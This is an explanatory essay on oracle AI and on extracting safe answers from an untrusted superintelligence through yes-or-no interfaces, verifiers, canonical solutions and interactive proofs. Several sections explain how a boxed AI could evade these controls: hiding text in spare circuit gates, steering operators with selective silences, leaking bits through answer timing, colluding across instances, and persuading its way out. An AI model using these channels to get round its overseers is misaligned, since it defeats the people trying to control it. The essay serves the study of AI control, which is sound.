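# Oracle AI limited to yes-or-no answers or checked solutions: what it can deliver and how safe it is

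## What an oracle AI is and what its answers can look like

An oracle AI is an AI system whose only action is to answer questions, so it changes the world only when somebody reads an answer and acts on it. AI safety researchers took up the idea as a way to get some use out of a system that is far more capable than its operators and whose aims they cannot check. Some of them would restrict the answers further, to a plain yes or no, an item from a list written in advance, or output that a simple program has tested and accepted. Narrower answers reduce both the harm an untrustworthy system can do and the help a good one can give, by amounts that depend on the question, the checker and the channel between them.

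An oracle is usually contrasted with a "genie", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the book, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one, while a "sovereign" pursues long-range aims in the world on its own. A genie asked for a better multiplication chip would design the chip, order the parts and deliver the product. An oracle would provide only a drawing, or something less. Commercial development has leaned toward genies. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) described the leading companies as increasingly focused on agents that plan, act and pursue goals across almost all the tasks people perform.

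Bostrom's reason for thinking the genie more dangerous is practical. Anyone prepared to confine a genie tightly might as well deny it access to the world and ask it for blueprints instead of actions. But the ranking is less secure than it looks, because each type can more or less emulate the others. If an oracle can explain how to build a genie, only the engineering remains. Whoever controls an oracle that works exactly as intended can also use it for good or ill. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, classifies oracles as genies whose one task is to answer safely.

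The word "oracle" has an older technical sense, which causes some confusion. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary black box that correctly answers any question of a certain kind in a single step. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) also uses the word for a component that a larger program consults on one subject, such as a computer algebra system that works out integrals. An oracle AI may fail or lie, so theorems about the black box apply to it only where something else rules out the lies.

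### Why a sealed box is not enough

A boxed AI is cut off from the world except through a single controlled output channel. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that a perfectly boxed AI can still affect the world, though only through its answers. A capable oracle might feign benevolence, bribe or blackmail its operators, or give advice whose distant consequences include its own release. In the paper's worst-case model, the oracle picks one output from a set o₁, o₂, …, oₙ and e. The ordinary outputs end the episode, while e eventually leads to escape, which earns the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward and can find e will pick it, whatever the question was.

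Nobody knows whether an e exists for any real system, and Armstrong and O'Rourke concede that it is unclear how easily answers can manipulate people. They mention some informal role-playing games in which the person playing the oracle persuaded the person playing the supervisor to let it out surprisingly often.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, rejected the idea that an AI that only answers questions has no goals, and so no reason to manipulate anyone. In a passage reprinted in *Superintelligence 15*, he argued that to find an extraordinary answer, a system has to decide what to learn and select one answer from all possible responses. He considered this a form of having goals, even though a person who tells a stranger the time doesn't notice having one. But searching for good answers does not by itself amount to a drive to escape confinement.

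In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) build on that gap by proposing a system that receives a true-or-false statement and returns a probability, or the symbol "noprediction" when a guardrail estimates that releasing the answer would be too risky. Training never rewards the system for what its predictions bring about, so they argue that it is highly unlikely to develop any preferences about outcomes. They describe earlier work on oracles as trying to contain a finished superintelligence, whereas they would keep the system contained from the start of training. Their safety theorem depends on assumptions about how training behaves and how rare dangerous predictors are. For one important stage, converting raw text into labelled claims, they have so far only listed requirements. An operator without this kind of safety assurance has to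 treat the answers themselves as suspect.

Experiments with current chatbots give some idea of how much free text can sway a reader. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which covered 18,978 conversations, AI shifted people's views more than human experts did, including former world champions of competitive debating. Coached experts matched the AI when it was limited to human speed and message length, which suggests that much of its advantage came from the volume of text it produced. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with a campaign video on an immigration question. The chatbots raised support by about 20 percentage points over a placebo, and the video raised it by 13.5. In the median conversation, the chatbot wrote 614 words and the human wrote 68. Hackenburg, Tappin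 and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found across 76,977 participants that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

None of this shows that a machine can talk a careful operator out of a security rule. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that the effects measured in studies have appeared outside them, although any political campaign or intelligence agency could use the technology. That is a fair reason to doubt that results from survey experiments carry over to elections. It is less reassuring for the operator of a boxed system who, rather like a study participant, reads the text alone and attentively. An oracle can also change what it describes without any intent to persuade. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that an honest forecast of an election may sway the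 election.

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave the main early treatment of oracle AI in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). They concluded that an oracle AI might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous. They thought much of the danger came from the people around the machine. An advanced oracle "can literally offer us the world", they wrote, and genuine altruism doesn't protect people from temptation, because the oracle may offer to end poverty or disease. Sarma and Hay list several of the precautions that came out of this work: physical security, removal of anything the system could use to move objects, a simulated world in which to observe it, output limited to yes or no, and a reset after every question.

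The yes-or-no limit restricts how much information a single reply can carry. The reset complements it by making it harder for the system to spread one piece of social engineering over many replies, but neither measure makes a reply more likely to be true.

### Five interfaces, from free text to a verified yes

An interface restrains a system by limiting what the system can choose. Different interfaces can be compared on the task of finding a circuit of at most 250 two-input logic gates that multiplies two 8-bit numbers. The specification (the formal statement of what a solution must satisfy) is easy to write for this task. A program can test any candidate circuit on every possible input, because there are only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers.

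If the system must pick its answer from a list L of permitted answers, one answer carries at most log₂|L| bits, where |L| is the number of entries. Doubling the list raises this limit by one bit. The limit restricts how elaborate a hidden message can be, but not how much harm an answer can do, since even a one-bit answer to the wrong question can cause great harm.

| Interface | What leaves the box | Capacity of one answer |
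|---|---|---|
| Free text | A circuit, plus any explanation and advice | 8,000 bits per 1,000 characters |
| Checked solution | A circuit that passed every test | log₂ of the number of circuit descriptions that pass |
| Short list | The number of one candidate out of 1,024 | 10 bits |
| Bare yes or no | An unsupported claim that a circuit exists, or that none does | 1 bit |
| Verified yes | "Yes" after a program has accepted a circuit, otherwise nothing | 1 bit at most |

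A system that answers in free text chooses everything it says, including which warnings to leave out and what to recommend next. If operators release only checked circuits, the system can't add commentary or deliver a wrong circuit, but it can still choose among the correct ones, and there may be a vast number of them. If 240 gates are enough, the ten spare gates can compute anything, as long as no output depends on them. Each spare gate has 16 possible types and at least 256 possible sources for each of its two inputs (the 240 working gates and the 16 input wires), which comes to 20 bits of free choice. Ten of them can hold 200 bits, or 25 characters of text, inside a circuit that multiplies perfectly. A stricter specification could forbid idle gates, but the system would still choose the order of the gates and the overall design. For this reason the essay *Pivotal acts using an unaligned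 AGI?* treats even a correct solution from an untrusted system as unsafe to look at. The exception is a canonical solution, which is the one picked out by a fixed rule, such as taking the shortest solution and breaking ties by dictionary order. Operators could in principle rebuild it from a series of reliable yes-or-no answers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke call an oracle that chooses from a short list a low-bandwidth oracle. The operators write the list L beforehand and leave out any answer that might lead to escape, or they estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. For the multiplier, engineers would draw up 1,024 candidate designs and the system would name one. It could deliberately name a bad one, but it could not add a design of its own, so it could not supply the right circuit if the engineers had left it out. The operators cannot safely get around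 a tight limit by dividing the question. If they trust messages of up to 5 bits and ask two oracles for half of a 10-bit answer each, the pair can express all 1,024 combinations, and the combined answer may be harmful even if each half is harmless.

Lists of this kind already occur in ordinary software. The model in *System 1 agents* (2026) scores up to 255 labelled options at a time, so its top choice carries just under 8 bits. It also returns a precise probability for every option, and together these can carry far more information than the choice itself. A low-bandwidth oracle would have to round the probabilities or discard them. The predictor of Bengio and colleagues would also need rounding. Whole percentages from 0 to 100, together with "noprediction", make 102 possible answers, or about 6.7 bits. Limiting a model to a list of answers does not prevent the larger system from being an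 agent. In *System 1 agents*, the model only answers questions, but a surrounding program assembles the chosen options into instructions for software tools, which makes the whole system an agent.

If the list of possible answers is cut to yes and no, the search problem of finding a circuit becomes the decision problem of whether one exists. Armstrong and O'Rourke think it highly unlikely that either answer would get the system released. But the answer comes without evidence, and the system could give a false yes that sends engineers after a circuit that does not exist, or a false no that ends a project that would have worked. Armstrong and O'Rourke would use rewards to make the system prefer the accurate answer.

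A verifier, which is a simple, trusted program, can eliminate false yes answers. It takes the circuit from the AI, counts the gates and runs the 65,536 tests. If everything passes, it releases one bit, meaning yes, and discards the circuit. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* calls this arrangement an NP-oracle AI, after NP, a class of problems in complexity theory. It describes the same set-up for mathematics, where the AI writes a formal proof and only the proof-checker's verdict is released. The circuit or proof serves as a certificate, which is evidence that makes a yes answer quick to check. No person ever sees the certificate, so nothing the AI hid in it reaches anyone.

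The system can still choose whether to submit a certificate. Silence from the verifier may mean that no such circuit exists, that the AI failed to find one, or that it found one and withheld it. Failing or refusing to supply an answer the AI could have supplied is called abstention. The essay regards this as a potentially fatal weakness because the AI could use well-chosen silences to steer the operators toward different questions and eventually a different plan. The timing of an answer can also leak information. If a yes could appear at any second within an hour, its arrival time would carry up to log₂ 3,600, or nearly 12 bits. The essay proposes releasing nothing before a fixed deadline and counting the absence of a certificate by then as non-cooperation. All of this assumes that the verifier has no bugs and the box has no other openings.

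### Which answers have short evidence

Complexity theory sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, and it explains why the verifier in an NP-oracle AI can confirm a yes but not a no. Its classes cover problems whose inputs can be any length, and a method counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length, n. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

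P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer efficiently without help. One example is whether a circuit's final gate outputs a 1, given the values on its input wires. A program can answer this by evaluating the gates in order.

NP contains the questions for which every yes has a short certificate that an efficient program can check, even if the certificate is hard to find. One example is the general form of the multiplier task, which is to decide, given a complete table of required outputs and a number s, whether some circuit with at most s gates reproduces the table. If one does, that circuit is the certificate. Every question in P is also in NP, but no one has proved whether the two classes differ.

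For coNP, the roles of yes and no are reversed. For example, a single working circuit refutes the claim that no circuit with at most s gates reproduces the table. Confirming the claim means excluding every circuit of that size, and nobody knows a general way to do this with a short proof. Most complexity theorists expect that no such way exists, though this is unproven. So even a fully cooperative AI may have no short proof to show the verifier when no such circuit exists. A particular table may still have a short proof that no small circuit fits it, and the operators can ask the AI for it in a separate question, where a valid proof counts as a yes answer.

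A multiplier for 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible input pairs, about 3 × 10³⁸, which is too many for any verifier to test. The claim that the circuit is right on every input is a coNP claim, since a single wrong product refutes it. Because no feasible amount of testing can confirm it, the AI would have to submit a proof of correctness along with the circuit.

PSPACE is a larger class, containing every question that a computer can answer with an amount of memory that grows only as a fixed power of the input's length, however long the computation takes. The essay's example is perfect play in many generalised games. One such game is Hex, in which two players each try to connect their own pair of opposite sides of a board. The question is whether the player to move can force a win from a given position on a board of any size. A program can follow one line of play to its end, note the result and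 reuse the same memory for the next line, although there may be too many lines for any computer to finish. P, NP and coNP all lie inside PSPACE because a program can try every possible certificate in the same way. But a winning strategy in Hex must cover every reply the opponent might make, so it can be exponentially long when written out in full. Nobody knows a short certificate for either a yes or a no to questions like this, so a verifier that only reads what the AI submits cannot be relied on to settle them.

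## Theorems on turning yes-or-no answers into full solutions

A verifier that releases one bit can confirm that a circuit or a proof exists, but it doesn't give the operators the circuit or proof itself. Complexity theory shows that, for many problems, they can reconstruct a full solution from a series of yes-or-no answers about its parts. *The NP genie*, a post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, compares such answers to the "hotter" and "colder" that parents call out while children hunt for hidden presents.

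### Fixing one variable at a time

The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT formula joins variables, each either 0 (false) or 1 (true), with "and", "or" and "not". The decision question is whether any choice of values makes the whole formula true. Such a choice, a satisfying assignment, serves as the certificate. Katz (2011), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, proves that anyone who can get correct answers to the decision question can also find an assignment efficiently. The proof is a short procedure, which complexity theorists call a search-to-decision reduction:

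1. Set x₁ to 0 and ask whether some choice of the remaining variables still makes the formula true.
2. If the answer is yes, keep x₁ = 0. If the answer is no, set x₁ to 1.
3. Leave x₁ fixed and treat x₂ in the same way, then x₃, and so on up to xₙ.

If the formula has a solution, at least one remains possible after every step, so the last step yields a complete solution. A formula with n variables takes n questions.

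The formula (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃) and (not x₂ or not x₃) has exactly two solutions, 010 and 101, where the digits are the values of x₁, x₂ and x₃ in order.

| Trial value | What remains of the formula | Answer | Value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | x₂ and (not x₂ or not x₃) | Yes | x₁ = 0 |
| x₂ = 0 | A clause that is already false | No | x₂ = 1 |
| x₃ = 0 | Nothing, since every clause is true | Yes | x₃ = 0 |

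The result is 010. Because the operators try 0 first at every step, correct answers always lead them to the first solution in dictionary order.

Katz extends the theorem to every NP-complete problem. These are the hardest problems in NP, in the sense that an efficient program can translate any NP question into a question about any one of them. The extension uses the bits of a certificate instead of variables. "Is there a certificate that begins with 0110?" is itself an NP question, because the rest of the certificate is the evidence for a yes. The operators can therefore translate it into a question about the original problem and ask that.

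Outside the NP-complete problems, the reduction can fail. An efficient algorithm can tell whether a number is composite, but Katz notes that complexity theorists do not believe an efficient algorithm for finding the factors exists, so an oracle that answered only "composite" or "prime" would not help with factoring. This matters less for an oracle AI because its operators can change the question. For example, they can ask whether 91 has a factor from 2 to 9, and the AI can submit 7 to the verifier. If they then narrow the range, the AI has no factor to submit for 2 to 5, can submit 7 again for 2 to 7, and has none for 2 to 6, so the four answers together identify 7 as a factor.

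### Christiano's procedure for proofs

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, applied the reduction to a hostile AI in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010). He imagined a genie far more intelligent than all human scientists and engineers combined, trapped in a bottle with a filter over the opening. The filter, an automatic proof-checker, accepts messages for a fixed period, say ten minutes, and reports exactly at the end whether it has received a valid proof. A fresh genie handles each question.

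The operators ask for a proof one bit long, then two bits, and so on until some genie succeeds, perhaps at ten million bits. They then ask for a proof of that length beginning with 0. If the filter reports a failure, they ask for one beginning with 1, and they extend the string bit by bit until it is complete. The result is the shortest proof the genies could find, and the first in dictionary order among proofs of that length.

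Christiano estimates that the method takes two questions per bit. One of his commenters explains that it takes n questions to find the length and another n to find the bits, while a search without any AI would have roughly 2ⁿ candidates to check. A ten-million-bit proof would therefore take 20 million questions, or about 380 years at ten minutes each. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* uses a quicker search for the length. Each question is a request for a certificate shorter than some number of bits, and each answer halves the remaining range, so about 24 questions are enough to find any length up to ten million bits. Finding the bits themselves still takes ten million questions, or about 190 years.

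### Isolating one solution with random constraints

Christiano also sketched a faster version that would need only about 80 questions for a trillion-bit proof. Eighty yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2⁸⁰ outcomes, which is too few to specify a trillion bits. So the AI sends one complete proof in the last round, after the operators have ensured that only one proof can pass the filter.

The operators do this with random constraints. For each bit position in the proof, they toss a coin to decide whether it belongs to a group, and a final toss decides whether the group must contain an even or odd number of 1s. Each proof has a one-in-two chance of meeting the constraint. If N proofs exist, about N/2ᵏ of them should meet k constraints, so only one or two should be left when k is close to log₂ N.

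In the small formula above, the solutions 010 and 101 differ in all three positions. A constraint separates them if its group contains an odd number of positions, which is true of four of the eight possible groups. So one random constraint leaves exactly one solution half the time, both a quarter of the time, and neither a quarter of the time.

The 80 questions come from two searches that halve the range at each step. The first finds the length of the shortest proof, which takes about 40 questions because 2⁴⁰ is roughly a trillion. The second finds the largest number of constraints that some proof of this length still meets, which takes about 40 more. At ten minutes per question, the exchange would take about 13 hours. The operators get a random proof of the shortest length. Christiano confirmed to a commenter that this method cannot deliver the proof that comes first in dictionary order.

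The method adapts a theorem of Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani, which Trevisan (2010) proves in *Computational Complexity Handout 7*. Suppose the number of solutions, |T|, is at least 2ᵏ and less than 2ᵏ⁺¹, and apply k + 2 random constraints. A given solution x passes with probability 1/2ᵏ⁺². If x passes, the probability that at least one other solution also passes is at most (|T| − 1)/2ᵏ⁺², which is less than 1/2. The probability that x passes alone is therefore at least 1/2ᵏ⁺³. Summing over at least 2ᵏ solutions gives a probability of at least 1/8 that exactly one passes. This is enough for Trevisan's purpose of finding a solution, because 35 independent attempts all fail to isolate one less than 1% of the time.

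Safety is more demanding, because an AI that can choose among a thousand passing proofs in the last round has about 10 bits of free choice. To avoid this, operators have to add constraints. With k + 11 constraints, the chance that a second solution passes alongside a given one drops below one in a thousand, but most attempts then yield no solution, and operators need one or two thousand attempts on average to get one. Christiano wrote that careful handling can make the chance of error negligible. The arithmetic supports this for a cooperative AI, but the operators have to ask more questions.

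### What taking away the choice achieves

With a canonical solution, the verifier guarantees correctness and a fixed rule selects among the correct solutions, so the AI has nothing to decide. In the 8-bit multiplier example, requiring the fewest gates removes the spare gates in which an AI could hide text, and a dictionary-order rule fixes the sequence in which the description lists the remaining gates. Random constraints have a similar effect because they leave the selection to chance.

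Christiano claimed that the genie would have "exactly zero influence" over which solution came out, in a sense he found strong but hard to formalise. Part of the difficulty is that a real AI is not omniscient, so it can offer only the shortest proof it can find. That proof depends on its abilities, so two equally honest systems could produce different "canonical" proofs.

Operators could also pose only problems that already have a single valid answer, such as writing a number as a product of primes in ascending order. In *Gatekeeper variation*, a forum discussion of this idea, one participant objected that it reduces the AI to a constraint solver, which would not have been a threat anyway, and that people would still have reasons to build something less restricted. The participant is right about the incentives, but the most capable solver available could be a general system with aims of its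 own, in which case the restriction would still be useful.

None of these methods improves a bad specification. In Christiano's own example, a user requests a cure for cancer, but almost all the cures that meet the stated conditions would also wipe out humanity. The selection rule will probably return a lethal cure even if the genie does not deliberately choose one. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* makes the same concession about algorithms that an oracle finds by minimising some measure of error. These algorithms can be unsafe for the same reasons as any other optimised algorithm, even though nobody chose them out of malice.

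The operators' protection depends on how rare dangerous solutions are. *How to safely use an optimizer*, an essay on obtaining good-enough outputs from an untrusted system, calculates this protection for a looser form of random constraint. Suppose 10³⁰ outputs would satisfy the specification and 10¹⁰ of them are dangerous. The operators choose a random function that sorts all outputs into 10²⁰ bins, and they accept only outputs in the first bin. The chance that this bin contains any dangerous output is at most 10¹⁰/10²⁰, or one in ten billion, while about 10¹⁰ harmless ones remain for the AI to find. The argument requires dangerous outputs to be rare among those that satisfy the specification, which the essay defends on the ground that a plan for taking over the world has to be highly optimised, and highly optimised outputs are rare.

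A critic of the essay replied that many dangerous plans are careless rather than treacherous. In his example, a laboratory asks the oracle for a plan to cure cancer and checks dozens of versions for treachery. Every version stores its results in a database with the default password, as almost any plan would. Outsiders find the database, copy the oracle and put it online without its safeguards. The essay's author answered that people can defend themselves against ordinary accidents and human hackers, for instance by keeping the machine off the internet, and that removing a superintelligent adversary is still a large gain. The critic pointed out that people had connected language models to the internet anyway. Another commenter compared the danger to giving James Watt a nuclear power plant without telling him about radioactivity.

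Both sides can be right, because random selection lowers the risk only to the share of acceptable plans that are dangerous. A random draw is fairly safe if that share is one in a million, but not if it is nine in ten. The shortest solution may be more dangerous than a random one, since any safeguard that the specification does not mention makes a solution longer.

### Finding the simplest model of a body of data

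The same questions can extract more than proofs. In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005), Aaronson argued that a fast method for all NP-complete problems would let people find the smallest circuit that outputs a table of past stock prices, or the complete works of Shakespeare, and perhaps learn from it how to predict the market or write another play. No known algorithm solves all NP-complete problems efficiently, so what an oracle AI could find would depend on its abilities.

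The operators would ask whether some circuit with at most s gates reproduces the data, use binary search to find the smallest such s, and then extract the circuit's description bit by bit. When the data are a complete table of a function's values, finding the smallest size is the Minimum Circuit Size Problem. Murray and Williams (2017), in *On the (Non) NP-Hardness of Computing Circuit Complexity*, note that nobody knows whether this problem is NP-complete, so the operators cannot rely on Katz's theorem for NP-complete problems. They can still ask the AI directly whether there is such a circuit whose description begins with given bits, because a yes has a certificate that the verifier can check.

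A small circuit is useful because it has no room to memorise. A contributor to the forum thread *What would you do with a solution to 3-SAT?* gives the example of the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, continued for another hundred terms. The smallest circuit that produces it would add the previous two numbers instead of storing them all, so it would also predict the next term.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains how learning theory turns this intuition into a bound. At most about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ circuits have descriptions that fit into 1,000 bits. A circuit that is wrong in more than 1% of cases matches m independent observations with probability at most 0.99ᵐ. The probability that any such bad circuit matches all of them is therefore at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × 0.99ᵐ, which is less than one in 500 million for 71,000 observations. So if the operators obtain a circuit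 of this size that fits 71,000 observations, they can be confident that it will be right about 99% of the time on new cases of the same kind. The amount of data needed grows only in proportion to the length of the description.

New cases have to come from the same source as the old ones, though, and the stock market example is weakest on this point. Another contributor to the thread remarked that the historical regularities would vanish once several traders had the same tool.

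The operators can obtain a prediction without seeing the circuit. *Learning algorithms from circuit lower bounds* (2020) treats the output of the smallest circuit that fits a function's known values as the right prediction of its next value. Suppose a function of three bits gives 0 for 000, 1 for 001, 0 for 010 and 1 for 011, and the operators want its value for 100. A circuit with no gates, which passes on the last input bit, fits all four known values and outputs 0 for 100. Neither of the other two input bits matches those values, so a circuit that fits them and outputs 1 for 100 would need at least one gate, and the prediction is 0. In general, if the smallest fitting circuit has s gates, the operators ask whether a circuit with s gates can fit the known values and output 0 on the new input, and then whether one can fit them and output 1. If only one answer is yes, they predict the corresponding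 output. If both are yes, the smallest circuit is not unique and the method gives no answer.

In his survey *P =? NP* (2017), Aaronson writes that a fast method for NP problems would automate only the kind of creativity whose products a program can quickly verify. The method could search for a 10-megabyte program that reproduces most of Wikipedia within a reasonable time, but it could search for a symphony as good as Mozart's only if somebody first wrote a program that could recognise one.

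Answers of this kind could also drive an agent. A contributor to the 3-SAT thread proposed asking first for a compact model of a machine's sensory data, and then for a sequence of actions that, according to the model, would probably bring about a chosen outcome. A simple program could then carry out the actions and repeat the two questions.

### The uncertified no

A yes from the verifier is reliable, but a no means only that it received no valid certificate. The post about the genie treats a failure to produce evidence as valuable information that none exists, which is reasonable only if the genie is trying to help.

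In the small formula, suppose the AI prefers the solution 101. When the operators ask about x₁ = 0, it could submit 010, but it stays silent, so they set x₁ to 1. When they ask about x₂ = 0, it submits 101 and the verifier releases a yes, so they set x₂ to 0. When they ask about x₃ = 0, it has nothing to submit, so they set x₃ to 1. They now have 101, a correct solution that the AI selected with a single false silence.

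The trick works on problems of any size. The AI chooses a solution w, submits it whenever it fits the question, and otherwise says nothing. Every yes then has a valid certificate, and the operators recover exactly w. During the search for the length, the AI can also withhold short proofs so that the search settles on a length that allows a proof containing a message. So the extraction procedure by itself does not limit which correct solution a willing AI can deliver.

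The operators can catch some failures. If they have a certified yes for proofs beginning with 0110, then a proof beginning with either 01100 or 01101 must exist, and silence on both proves that the AI has failed or held back. This test misses an AI that sticks to one w, because it never falls silent on both. The operators might still catch such an AI if somebody independently finds a shorter solution. One of Christiano's commenters suggested releasing a solution only if the AI also proves that no shorter one exists. Christiano doubted that even a very capable AI could supply such a proof, and checking every shorter string becomes impractical once there are more than about 2⁷⁰ of them.

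Random constraints have the same weakness. If 2¹⁰⁰ proofs exist, an honest search settles at about 100 constraints. But if the AI stays silent whenever there are more than 60, the operators will settle for 60. That leaves the AI about 2⁴⁰ proofs to choose from, or 40 bits of free choice in the final message. *How to safely use an optimizer* therefore warns against relaxing the constraint after a silence. Drawing new constraints of the same strength is safer, but the AI can still reject solutions until a random draw allows one that suits it.

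The theorems apply only if the AI does its best on every question. Christiano hoped to ensure this by rewarding each genie for a success and destroying it for a failure, but he withdrew the argument after commenters pointed out that separate genies might coordinate. The alternative is to make the AI prove its "no" answers as well. According to *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, this would be enough for safe extraction, and interactive proofs can provide such proofs in principle.

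### Extraction by the user

Limiting each answer to one bit also does little to restrain a user who asks many questions. The user could tell an oracle AI to settle on a plan for a crime, written in at most 1,000 characters, and then ask whether the first bit is 1, whether the second is, and so on. At eight bits per character, this takes up to 8,000 questions, or about two and a quarter hours at one per second. Resetting the AI after every question does not prevent this, because the user can include the bits obtained so far in the next question. The AI might refuse, but then the protection comes from its own judgement rather than the one-bit limit.

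A verifier rules out some harmful texts, such as plans for a crime, because no program can test whether the plan would succeed. It does not rule out harmful texts that are easy to check. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* says such an oracle could clearly find software vulnerabilities and break cryptographic systems. A user could recover a 128-bit key with 128 questions, one for each bit, starting with whether any key beginning with 0 turns an intercepted message into readable text. A cap of 100 questions per user would not prevent this, because only 28 bits would remain unknown, and an ordinary computer can try all 268 million possibilities.

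## Theorems on what a weak checker can confirm through dialogue

The extraction procedures fail if the AI stays silent about an existing solution, because a verifier that only reads certificates cannot tell this silence from an honest no. An interactive proof can supply evidence that no solution exists. A strong, untrusted prover exchanges messages with a weak verifier, which then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. An honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim (completeness), and no prover can convince it of a false one except with small probability (soundness).

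The conversation helps only if the prover cannot predict the verifier's questions. Otherwise, the prover could write out the whole conversation beforehand and submit it as an ordinary certificate. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* notes that interactive proofs whose verifier makes no random choices therefore cover only problems in NP.

### Checking a sum with random challenges

The basic technique is the sum-check protocol, which can confirm how many solutions a formula has. For example, the formula "x or y" has three solutions among its four possible assignments. The verifier first turns the formula into a polynomial by replacing "A and B" with AB, "not A" with 1 − A, and "A or B" with A + B − AB. This gives g(x, y) = x + y − xy, which equals 1 for each solution and 0 for the remaining assignment, so its sum over all 0/1 inputs is 3. Unlike the formula, the polynomial can also be evaluated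 at other numbers, such as x = 4. The arithmetic is modulo 101, so only the remainder after division by 101 counts, and −2 is the same as 99.

| Step | Message | Verifier's check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The prover claims a total of 3 and sends s₁(X) = X + 1, its value for g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) | s₁(0) + s₁(1) = 1 + 2 = 3, as claimed |
| 2 | The verifier sends the random challenge 4 | s₁(4) = 5 becomes the new total to confirm |
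| 3 | The prover sends s₂(Y) = 4 − 3Y, its value for g(4, Y) | s₂(0) + s₂(1) = 4 + 1 = 5, as required |
| 4 | The verifier draws the random number 2 | s₂(2) = −2 = 99, and g(4, 2) = 4 + 2 − 8 = −2 = 99, so it accepts |

If the prover instead claims a total of 4, it cannot send X + 1, because 1 + 2 is not 4. It could send 2X + 1, which passes the first check because 1 + 3 = 4. But this line meets the true one, X + 1, only at X = 0, so the challenge 4 commits the prover to a total of 9 when the true value is 5. The prover could then send 4 + Y, since 4 + 5 = 9. This line meets the true one, 4 − 3Y, only at Y = 0. At the final number, 2, the prover's line gives 6 while g(4, 2) is 99, so the verifier rejects.

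A false claim survives a round only if the verifier's challenge is the point where the false line crosses the true one. Two different lines cross at most once, and the verifier picks from 101 numbers, so a false claim survives each round with probability at most 1/101 and the whole protocol with probability at most 2/101. For n variables, polynomials of degree at most d in each variable, and arithmetic modulo a prime p, the overall bound is nd/p. With 100 variables, degree 3 and a prime near 10⁴⁰, this bound is below 10⁻³⁷.

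The bound holds only if the prover sends each polynomial before it learns the verifier's next challenge. A prover that knew the first challenge would be 4 could send 73X + 16. This passes the check for the false total, because 16 + 89 = 105 = 4 modulo 101, and it takes the correct value, 5, at X = 4. The prover could then send only honest messages, and the verifier would accept the false total. A boxed AI must therefore have no way to read or predict the verifier's random numbers.

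### Proving that nothing exists

The same protocol can prove that the answer is no. The formula "(x or y) and not x and not y" has no solutions, so its polynomial, h(x, y) = (x + y − xy)(1 − x)(1 − y), sums to 0. An honest prover sends X − X², which is 0 at both X = 0 and X = 1. The verifier's challenge is 4, where this polynomial equals −12. The prover then sends −12 + 21Y − 9Y², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to −12. The verifier's final number is 2, where this polynomial equals −6. Since h(4, 2) is also −6, the verifier accepts. Because the polynomials have degree 2 in each variable, a lying prover would escape detection with probability at most 4/101.

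The sum-check lets the checker confirm that a formula has no solutions without listing every failed assignment. For a formula with 100 variables, that list would have about 10³⁰ entries, while the sum-check takes 100 rounds and one evaluation of the polynomial. The prime p has to be larger than the number of assignments, because otherwise a formula with exactly p solutions would have a total of 0 modulo p and appear to have none.

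The complexity class IP contains the questions that have an interactive proof with an efficient verifier. In 1992, Adi Shamir published a proof that IP equals PSPACE. His protocol extends the sum-check from counting to statements with alternating conditions, such as "there is a move x such that for every reply y there is a move z that wins". It represents "for every y" by multiplying the values at y = 0 and y = 1, and "there is an x" by combining the two values A and B into A + B − AB. Each of these steps can double the degree of the polynomial, so the protocol needs extra rounds that replace powers such as y² with y, which has the same values at 0 and 1.

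A program that settles a yes-or-no question within PSPACE's memory limit can reverse its final answer and stay within that limit. Correct no answers to PSPACE questions, including those that establish coNP claims, therefore have interactive proofs just as yes answers do. For example, a prover could convince a weak verifier that a Hex position is lost without writing out a reply to every possible line of play.

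### The IP-oracle AI

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* uses this theorem to strengthen its NP-oracle AI into what it calls an IP-oracle AI. The AI in the box acts as the prover and talks only to the verifier. Only the verdict leaves the box, and the operators discard the conversation. As before, the system outputs either a bit that the question already determined or nothing.

Requiring the AI to prove its "no" answers fixes the flaw in extracting canonical solutions. In the earlier example, one false silence was enough to steer the operators from the solution 010 to 101. With an IP-oracle AI, the operators move on only after receiving a certificate or a proof that none exists. The AI cannot prove that no solution begins with 0, because 010 does, so it can only help the operators reach 010 or stop the procedure.

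Unlike in Christiano's procedure, the result does not depend on how hard the AI tried, because the operators accept a length as the shortest only after the AI has proved that no shorter certificate exists. They could instead pose the whole task at once by asking for the shortest certificate, with ties broken by dictionary order. This task is also in PSPACE.

The chance of accepting a false claim stays small over a long extraction, though the AI can still refuse to take part. If the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰ per question, the chance of even one false acceptance over ten million questions is below 10⁻²².

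### The work of an honest prover

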